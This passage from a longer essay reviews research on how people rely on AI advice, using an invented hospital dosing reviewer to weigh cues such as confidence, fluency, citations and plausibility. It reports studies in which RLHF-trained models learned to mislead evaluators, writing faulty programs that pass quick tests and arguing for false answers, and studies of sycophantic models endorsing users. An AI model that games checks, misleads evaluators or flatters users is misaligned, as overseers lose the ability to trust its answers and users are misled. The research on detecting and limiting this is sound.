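The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one still lowered their scores. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. Scores improved, especially with a correct chatbot, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. Pay and feedback may have weakened the chatbot's effect a little, but the experiment cannot separate their influence because people received both. Across the studies, people followed the chatbot more if they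 trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they contrast it with handing a defined task to a calculator. The scores don't fully support that term, because someone who read a wrong answer carefully and found it convincing would lose as many points as someone who copied it without thinking.

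In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the study had 3,700 participants and that the bad advice lowered the share from 64% to 34%.

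These figures give a rough estimate of both errors. When the chatbot gave bad advice, 66% of participants chose the fund it promoted, though 36% would have chosen it without advice. When the advice was good, about 85% followed it, so around 15% rejected a correct recommendation on a choice with an objectively right answer. Participants were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to agree with the chatbot when its advice was good as when it was bad.

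If the dosing reviewer's approval were equally weak evidence, her approving a change the advisor had passed would cut the risk only from 3.3% to about 2.6%. A trained reviewer reading code may well do better than an online participant choosing a fund, but a hospital that relies on her as a safeguard should find out how much better.

### Disliking an advisor and following it anyway

In 2015, well before chatbots became common, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. Their participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Live Science's *Some people love AI, others hate it. Here's why* describes the broader pattern as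 a preference for flawed human judgment, particularly after people see an algorithm make even one error. It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model that errs, but the participants who did so were wrong to switch to a forecaster who erred more.

Later experiments have often found that people say they prefer human advice but don't act accordingly. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, that she ran with Andreas Kappes at what is now City St George's, University of London. In each round, participants decided how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and could then change the amount. The standard measure of how far they moved is:

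weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. For example, an investor who plans to invest $400, is advised to invest $600, and settles on $486 has given the advice a weight of 0.43. This was the average weight in the first experiment, and it did not differ between AI and human advisors, although participants had expressed a slight preference for humans. Only people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of advisor they favored.

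Musso and Kappes published three experiments with more than 1,250 people in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to a Russian news report, *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), most participants said they would rather have a human advisor, but with real money at stake they followed AI advice about as much as human advice. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The researchers did not examine whether the advice was good, so the results can't show over-reliance or under-reliance. The results do suggest that a low opinion of AI gives people little protection when its advice is bad.

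*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them, yet most chose the professional when given the choice. The AI's advantage shrank when people could see how their investments were doing, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Greubel and colleagues also found that human advisors, whom they paid to be persuasive, influenced people significantly less than the chatbot did.

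Trust can also be high without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Advisors may have less influence over donations because these depend heavily on personal values. Still, predicting people's behavior from their answers to a trust questionnaire would have given the wrong result both here and in the investment experiments.

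Some evidence points the other way. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" for decisions. The subject may matter too. Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies in which people preferred human experts, more so in health care than in finance, but adjusted their judgments in response to AI about equally in both fields.

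People discount advice that conflicts with their own opinion, whether it comes from an AI or a human. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review that found people typically move about a third of the way toward someone else's advice, though averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. Musso's participants moved a little further than that with either kind of advisor. Much under-reliance on AI may therefore come from ordinary attachment to one's own opinion rather than from distrust of AI.

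People probably accepted so much bad advice about films partly because they could consult the AI before giving any answer, whereas Musso's participants had already committed themselves to a figure. An investor can also choose an amount between their own and the AI's, but someone answering a question about a film can't compromise between a scooter and a Toyota.

Experts might be more inclined to overrule an AI, and some managers and policymakers worry that experts would do so when the AI is right. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a large European savings bank. Giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

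### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants did not know that. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought she was more than 50% likely to be right, and paid participants with access to the AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. They were too confident, but given that confidence, they were right to answer.

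Even the participants' confidence may have had some basis. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. A participant who was used to those models had some reason to expect good answers. The researchers never told participants which model gave the advice, so nobody could know it was a weaker one.

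The results are therefore poor evidence that people trust AI too much in general, but better evidence that they cannot tell from an advisor's answers when it is worse than they expect. Owen had the same problem after his advisor's update. By covertly changing their chatbot, Shaw and Nave came close to running the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust suggests. Participants could have checked the puzzles, but their trust changed far too little to protect them.

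The same pattern appears among professionals. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 50 analysts used the company's coding agent to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. For each of five decisions, the researchers secretly chose at random which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts followed its preference on almost all of the decisions they made. Later, about half of those surveyed rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's. None of the options was wrong, so this was not over-reliance. But a different draw would have led many of the analysts to different choices, and they would probably have felt just as responsible for those.

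None of this means that people would do better without advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a right answer added 25 points and a wrong one subtracted 15, so the chatbot would raise average scores if it were right more than 37.5% of the time:

25p − 15(1 − p) > 0 when p > 0.375

Here p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. If p were 90% and people kept treating its answers the same way, the average gain would be 21 points. Greubel and colleagues' rounded figures of 20 and 30 points give a threshold of 60%. This threshold is higher partly because most participants could already pick the better fund on their own, which left less to gain and more to lose.

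Evidence from ordinary use fits this. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of an American wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024, and linked their conversations with it to their trades. Adopting the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks toward index funds by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. These investors may have gained because most of the advice was sound, even if they were as bad at spotting wrong answers as the people in the experiments.

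A hospital has a different concern, because it employs the reviewer partly to catch the advisor's mistakes. The experiments provide little evidence of how many she would catch when mistakes are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when an AI is usually right. Earlier research they cite found that people check automated aids less closely as they come to trust them, which suggests that a good advisor's occasional errors could be especially easy to miss. With the invented figures, about one in 30 of the changes the advisor passes is unsafe, so the reviewer could approve dozens in a row without seeing a reason to check more carefully.

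## Judging an answer by how it is presented

A reviewer who cannot tell from the content of an advisor's answer whether it is wrong may judge it by cues instead. Cues are surface features, such as tone, length or citations, that a reader takes as signs of an answer's quality. People regularly judge one another by cues, often sensibly. For example, a pharmacist who hesitates over a dose probably has a reason to.

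### When a cue is evidence

A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Take another invented advisor, which is right 80% of the time. It sounds confident on 90% of its right answers and on 80% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Sounds confident | Sounds unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
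| Answer is wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 confident answers, 720 are right, or about 82%. The likelihood ratio of a confident tone is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so it raises the odds that an answer is right only from 4 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. This effect is easy to overestimate because nearly all the right answers sound confident and most of the confident answers are right. Both would also be true of an advisor that always sounded confident, whose tone would be no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

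An unsure tone is more useful here. Only 80 of the 120 unsure answers are right, so an unsure tone lowers the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 67%. But the advisor rarely sounds unsure, and 160 of its 200 wrong answers come without that warning.

Suppose the reviewer has a colleague who is also right 80% of the time and also sounds confident on 90% of his right answers, but on only 30% of his wrong ones. When he sounds confident, he is right 92% of the time. If she judges the advisor's tone the way she has learned to judge his, she will overrate its confident answers by ten percentage points. Her habit works well with her colleague, but the advisor sounds confident on a larger share of its wrong answers.

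### Stated confidence and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can learn from the wording of an answer. Across its experiments, 301 people in the United States read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

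The models' confidence and their readers' confidence were both scored by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and always rating right answers higher scores 1. The models' confidence, taken from their internal probabilities, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers through the text.

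In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose with each step in stated certainty and with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words.

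Length could not have been a useful cue in that experiment, because the instructions set it without regard to whether the answer was right. It may be slightly useful when the instructions don't set it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that errors were 0.32 percentage points less common for every extra 100 characters. By that estimate, an answer 500 characters longer than another is 1.6 points less likely to be wrong, a difference too small to be of much use to a reader.

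Stated uncertainty is a more promising guide to whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer the model had given a low probability. In those cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be right, and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

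However, judging the models better did not lead participants to choose better answers. Few of them knew the subjects, so most could not correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled a model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. A hospital reviewer is in a better position because she can act on a doubt without knowing the right answer, by holding the change back until someone has tested it.

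### Fluency and friendliness

A chatbot can write fluently, as it can in the expert style Magnus warned about, without the knowledge that usually lies behind such writing in people. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't indicate what they would in a person. People have learned to discount an advertiser's praise because they know praise takes little effort and can see the motive. A chatbot's fluency, by contrast, looks as if it took effort and has no visible motive.

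Language models can give polished answers that are false, partly because of how they learn. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain that a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It learns grammar and spelling almost perfectly because they follow recurring patterns. But a private person's birthday may appear only once, and the model can't work it out from any pattern. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will still give the wrong dates in well-formed sentences. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, about three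 centuries too late.

Heersmink and colleagues add that chatbots resemble people in ways unrelated to accuracy. Chatbots use the word "I", and ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if someone were typing. Even the delay before a reply can look like thinking. The researchers suggest that such features lead some users to trust a chatbot without good reason.

These arguments are mostly theoretical, and Maynard reports no experiment of his own. He cites evidence that people treat fluent statements as truer, but that research predates chatbots. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, though the evidence so far suggests the opposite. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence followed the chatbot less.

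Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked 477 people to try an AI assistant that gave out misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. People trusted the more conversational version more. The researchers attribute this to chatty replies suppressing a common stereotype of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgment. If so, the stereotype had been partly protecting people. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the false claims were about health, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

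In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people each answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything they liked. Those whose chatbot had been instructed to be warm and friendly and to use emojis agreed with its wrong answers more often. However, they were not significantly less accurate on those questions, presumably because many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer then picked a different wrong one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warmth influences people than that it harms them.

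Participants who rated their knowledge of chatbots more highly did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly worse when it was right. Those with more general trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right but worse when it was wrong. Knowledge of chatbots therefore seems to help people tell good answers from bad ones, whereas trust seems only to make them accept more answers, right or wrong.

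Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether friendly answers are less accurate. They took replies from real chatbot conversations, had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five language models on the results. They then compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

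Retraining in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The cold models' accuracy mostly held steady or improved, which suggests that warmth itself caused the errors.

Across different models, friendliness may be a weak sign of lower accuracy. The study compared versions of a model, not answers from one version, so it doesn't show that a single advisor's friendlier answers are more often wrong. On standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, nearly all the warm models did as well as their originals. A company could therefore release an update that makes its advisor friendlier and leaves its test scores unchanged, but causes more mistakes in conversation. Someone like Owen, who judges an advisor by its brand, would notice only that it had become more pleasant to use.

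### Citations

Citations can raise people's trust in an AI's answer even when they are irrelevant or wrong. They look like a better cue than tone because a reader could check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a similar result from a large experiment on a representative sample of Americans. They trusted AI search more when it supplied links and citations, including incorrect and invented ones.

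In both experiments, people responded to the presence of citations, which is evidence that an answer is correct only if the advisor cites sources more often when it is right. Many advisors cite sources whether or not they are right. Yazan and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to include links every time, so links were about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The links could still have helped anyone who followed them. But a browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, and excluding AI tools, only 1% of those pages came from the chatbot's links.

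Ding and colleagues also found that trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Some may have lost trust because of what they found, but people who already doubt an answer are also more likely to check it. The researchers had predicted the link, reasoning that people check less when they trust more.

Even together, confidence, polish, length and citations may be weaker evidence that an answer is right than a reader expects. If each had the likelihood ratio of 1.125 from the invented example, and the four were independent, they would raise the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 86%. In practice they would probably raise it less, since the same training shapes all four.

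### How training can empty a cue

A cue that used to track accuracy can stop doing so once developers train a system to please the people who rely on it. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback after a language model has learned to predict text. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to score well with the second. Although the developers want correct answers, they reward answers that the second model predicts people will approve of, and people who are short of time approve of some answers that only look correct.

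If raters prefer a confident tone, for instance, this training makes that tone more common in wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the invented advisor now sounds confident on 90% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, so a reader can learn nothing from the tone about whether an answer is right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small models trained by ordinary methods and not instructed to deceive. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. In one version, training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On a matched set of questions, evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after.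 They misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions.

The second task was closer to the hospital reviewer's work. Programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and in a pilot study they typically ran two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model wrote some faulty programs that passed every test the students devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The students' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. Passing a quick test was weaker evidence that a program worked once the model had been trained on such tests.

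Those results come from models that are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. Kalai and colleagues report that models now make up facts much less often than early ones did, but they identify another incentive that still encourages confident guessing. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who choose models by their scores will tend to choose the guesser.

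A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, then a model that has a chance p of being right should answer only when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any chance of being right above zero. With a penalty of 3 points, that chance must be above 75%, and with a penalty of 9, above 90%. Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 factual questions, each of which stated an equivalent scoring rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

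They also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two replies disagree. When no scoring rule was stated, the published scores imply that this cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% of the questions to 9%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 72% to 87%. Its accuracy across all questions fell from 71% to 61%, which would make it look like a worse model on an ordinary leaderboard. When a model declines the questions it is unsure about, the fact that it has answered is a useful cue that the answer is right. Scoring that gives no credit for declining discourages developers from building such models.

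Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalties in the questions of existing tests. When they did this, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Scores improved even when the penalty was zero because the models then used the second reply to choose a better answer instead of declining.

### Cues that can stay informative

An overseer should ignore tone and polish when the advisor is untested. But presentation can be informative if somebody has tested whether a particular feature of it tracks this advisor's accuracy, or if that feature leads the reader to evidence that the advisor did not produce.

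Confidence figures can meet the first condition. But an answer marked "97% sure" is no better than one given in a confident tone until somebody has checked how often answers with that mark are right, just as one would check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The source of the figure also matters. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which asking a model for its confidence gave less accurate results than reading its internal probabilities, but an overseer can read those only if the developer makes them available.

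In the dosing example, suppose the advisor now marks each "safe" as high or low confidence, and the hospital has compared these marks with what it later learned about past changes. As before, 30 of the 912 changes that the advisor passes are unsafe. All the numbers are again invented:

| Advisor's answer | Changes | Unsafe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", high confidence | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| "Safe", low confidence | 212 | 23 | 11% |

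Without the confidence marks, every "safe" left a risk of 3.3%. With them, a high-confidence "safe" is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 11, while a low-confidence "safe" leaves the risk at 10%, the same as before the reviewer asked. She also knows that 23 of the 30 unsafe changes the advisor passed are among the low-confidence answers. These figures apply only to the version that the hospital tested. If the developer later rewards the advisor for sounding sure, it could mark more unsafe changes as high-confidence "safe", just as an advisor can learn to give wrong answers in a confident tone.

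Citations can meet the second condition only if someone opens them. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a thorough way to check them, which is to break an answer into single statements, check whether the cited source supports each one, and separately check whether that source is credible. Both checks are necessary because an advisor can report an unreliable website accurately or attribute a made-up claim to a good journal. An overseer rarely has time to check a whole answer this way, but she may be able to check the one or two statements her decision depends on.

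Reminding people to check seems to achieve little by itself. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon, some a verification button they had to click before continuing, some a button they could ignore, and some nothing. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. And because the assistant gave only misinformation, the experiment can't show whether checking would have preserved people's trust in true answers.

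When the reviewer does open a source, it can count for or against the answer. Suppose the advisor approves a change and cites the hospital's own guideline for the maximum dose in patients with kidney failure. If the guideline gives the same maximum, she has support for that figure from a document the advisor's training cannot have altered. If the guideline doesn't mention kidney failure, it doesn't support the figure, and she has an undercutting defeater. If it gives a lower maximum, she has a rebutting defeater.

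## Judging the advisor by whether its claims seem plausible

Often an advisor cites no source the reviewer can open, and she may not learn for months whether a change was safe. But she knows something about dosing, so she can compare the advisor's answer with what she already believes. She trusts the advisor a little more if the answer fits and a little less if it sounds wrong. Researchers call this belief-based updating. Outcome-based updating compares a source's claims with answers that later become known.

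Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a speaker claiming that the Earth is flat. A listener who judges the speaker by the claim's plausibility becomes very slightly more inclined to believe the claim and less inclined to trust the speaker. Some philosophers have considered this method a rational way to handle sources of unknown quality.

### A perfect source or a random one

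The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of this reasoning in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes its two main assumptions: a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable source answers at random, asserting the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. Real sources are rarely like either, but a hearer who is unsure which kind she faces will treat the source as partly reliable.

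Let *h* be the hearer's probability that the claim is true and *r* her probability that the source is reliable. The model assumes that the two are independent at the start. When the source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

new h = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

new r = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The term (1 − r)a is the chance that the source is unreliable and asserts the claim anyway. With *r* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

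| Belief in the claim before | Belief after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.6 | 0.71 |

Nobody has checked anything in any of these cases. Trust rose or fell only because of what the hearer already believed.

Under the second formula, trust rises whenever *h* is greater than *a*, that is, when the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source is to assert it. The result depends heavily on how the hearer expects an unreliable source to behave. Suppose the dosing reviewer knows that 90% of changes are safe and tries a new advisor that, unknown to her, answers "safe" to everything. Ten such answers raise her trust from 0.6 to 0.998 if she assumes that an unreliable advisor would say "safe" half the time, but lower it to 0.34 if she assumes that it would always say "safe".

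An answer of "unsafe", by contrast, would cut her trust from 0.6 to 0.23 under the coin-toss assumption, because she thought it only 10% likely that the change was unsafe. She would then put the risk at 31%. Yet for the advisor in the original example, whose error rates were known, an "unsafe" meant a risk of about 80%. If she judged that advisor by plausibility, its most useful answers would make her trust it less.

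### Sources that are worse than random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source is a random one. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also includes anti-reliable sources, whose claims are false more often than random claims would be. A thermometer with its scale upside down is an example. Anyone who recognized such a source could learn from it by believing the opposite of its claims.

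Olsson's hearer considers every possible reliability *x*, from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. She gives each a weight τ(x), and *M* is the weighted average. When the source asserts a claim, she revises both her belief and the weights:

new h = Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

If *M* is above 0.5, the assertion makes the claim more believable. If *M* is 0.3, a claim she thought 50% likely falls to 30%. The second formula shifts weight toward higher reliabilities when the source says something she already thought likely, and toward lower ones when it says something she thought unlikely.

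In principle, then, she can learn that a source is usually wrong. But suppose she starts with no opinion about a claim and an average trust of 0.67, and the source asserts the claim three times. Under the formulas, her belief rises to 67%, then 80%, then 90%, and her trust rises to 0.75. The numbers would be the same if an honest source had asserted a true claim, so if the claim is false, she has become more confident in both the falsehood and its source.

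### What the simulations found

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested Olsson's method on simulated agents. Each agent received ten reports from one source about whether a single claim was true. Hahn and colleagues varied both the source's real reliability and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each combination 1,000 times and scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth. For comparison, they included agents that assumed every source was right 66% of the time and never revised that figure. Merdes and colleagues later added a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

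In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), agents that updated their trust in a source were about as accurate as agents that kept it fixed, and slightly less accurate when sources were fairly reliable. None of the agents coped with anti-reliable sources, which are wrong more often than right, although Olsson's model can represent them. Starting from neutral trust would not have helped, because an Olsson agent whose trust begins at 0.5 learns nothing from the source.

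When Olsson's agents knew the base rate, meaning how often the claim was true, they estimated their sources' reliability much better, at least for claims that were nearly always true or nearly always false. They also made smaller errors with anti-reliable sources, though large errors remained in many cases. But with very reliable sources and extreme base rates, knowing the base rate made them less accurate, because they trusted their expectations so much that they almost ignored the reports. A hospital where nearly every change is safe could have the same problem with a good advisor.

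These agents revised their trust after each report and carried the result forward, so their conclusions depend partly on the order of the reports. A fully consistent Bayesian would consider all the reports together. Merdes and colleagues point out that her final belief in the claim would then depend on her initial trust and the whole set of reports, so revising her trust along the way would not change it. They conclude that neither model solves the problem of judging a source with no record of past successes.

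The simulations cover a harder case than the reviewer's in one respect, because all ten reports concerned one claim. She sees answers about many changes and can learn about the advisor from the ones she understands well, unless she is equally unsure about everything it says.

In later simulations, agents also talked to one another. Hahn and colleagues (2024) gave each communicating agent a "shadow" that received the same evidence but heard nothing from other agents. Communication made beliefs more accurate when the evidence was good and could make them less accurate when it was poor. Updating trust again made little difference to accuracy, but it made groups more likely to polarize, with some members almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Shadows polarized only when they updated their trust. Communication increased polarization further, especially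 in large networks.

Two people can begin to polarize after hearing the same claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if one reviewer thinks a claim is 80% likely, another thinks it is 20% likely, and both start with 0.6 trust in an advisor, hearing the advisor assert the claim raises the first reviewer's trust to 0.71 and lowers the second's to 0.375. They will then give different weight to the advisor's next answer, even if both care only about being right.

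### Whether people reason this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their trust like this. In one experiment, 131 people rated speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, then read a claim by each speaker and rated them again. For example, a nurse recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, expected claims again raised the ratings, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive.

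Another experiment, with 416 people, didn't mention reliability. Some participants read that Michael had recommended valium or drinks, and then that he had told them a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. Across several such stories, people found the second claim more convincing when the first was expected than when it was unexpected, by about 0.6 points out of 10. They seem to have revised their trust without being prompted.

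People sometimes also treated a source as anti-reliable. For instance, participants tended to believe a claim recommending a cough remedy less after learning that it came from a drug addict. This happened in the original experiment and its repeat. The speakers were fictional people, so the results show a general habit, not how people treat AI systems in particular.

Collins and colleagues point out that participants did not know the unexpected claims were false, and had initially rated them as at least somewhat convincing. Participants were responding to a "likely track record", a guess at how often the speaker would be right. People can make such guesses far more often than they can check facts, so any bias in the guesses could affect many judgments.

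### Why this rewards sycophancy

A source that repeats what its hearer already believes will gain trust under belief-based updating, whether or not the belief is true. In AI systems, this is part of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear. Sycophancy breaks the assumption in Bovens and Hartmann's model that an unreliable source takes no account of the hearer's opinion. A perfect sycophant will assert any claim it knows the user believes, so *a* is 1 for those claims. If the user thinks a claim 80% likely and allows for sycophancy, hearing the advisor agree should lower her trust from 0.6 to about 0.55. If she instead assumes that an unreliable advisor has a one-in-two chance of asserting the claim, her trust rises to about 0.71.

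Measurements suggest that sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 models and people responded to personal problems. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On online forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said on average that the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

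They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants read an AI's response to an imagined dispute, or discussed a real dispute of their own with an AI. Those whose AI took their side trusted its competence 6% to 8% more than those whose AI took the other side, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as others called the non-sycophantic AI that. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the difference in endorsement at 49% and report three experiments with 2,405 people.

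In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in trust may therefore reflect dislike of a critic, and a neutral advisor might have been trusted more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving one model four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement but remained respectful, a baseline version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

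About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the baseline, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others. Their ratings of the baseline and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. The participants had not seen the factual test, and their tasks gave them few chances to catch a model abandoning a correct answer. But an overseer who judged an advisor by how trustworthy it seemed in conversation would have had the same limited evidence, and would have tended to prefer the less accurate versions to the objective one.

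Agreement seems to improve people's ratings of a response only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. People can apparently recognize crude flattery, so moderate agreement may be the greater danger to an overseer.

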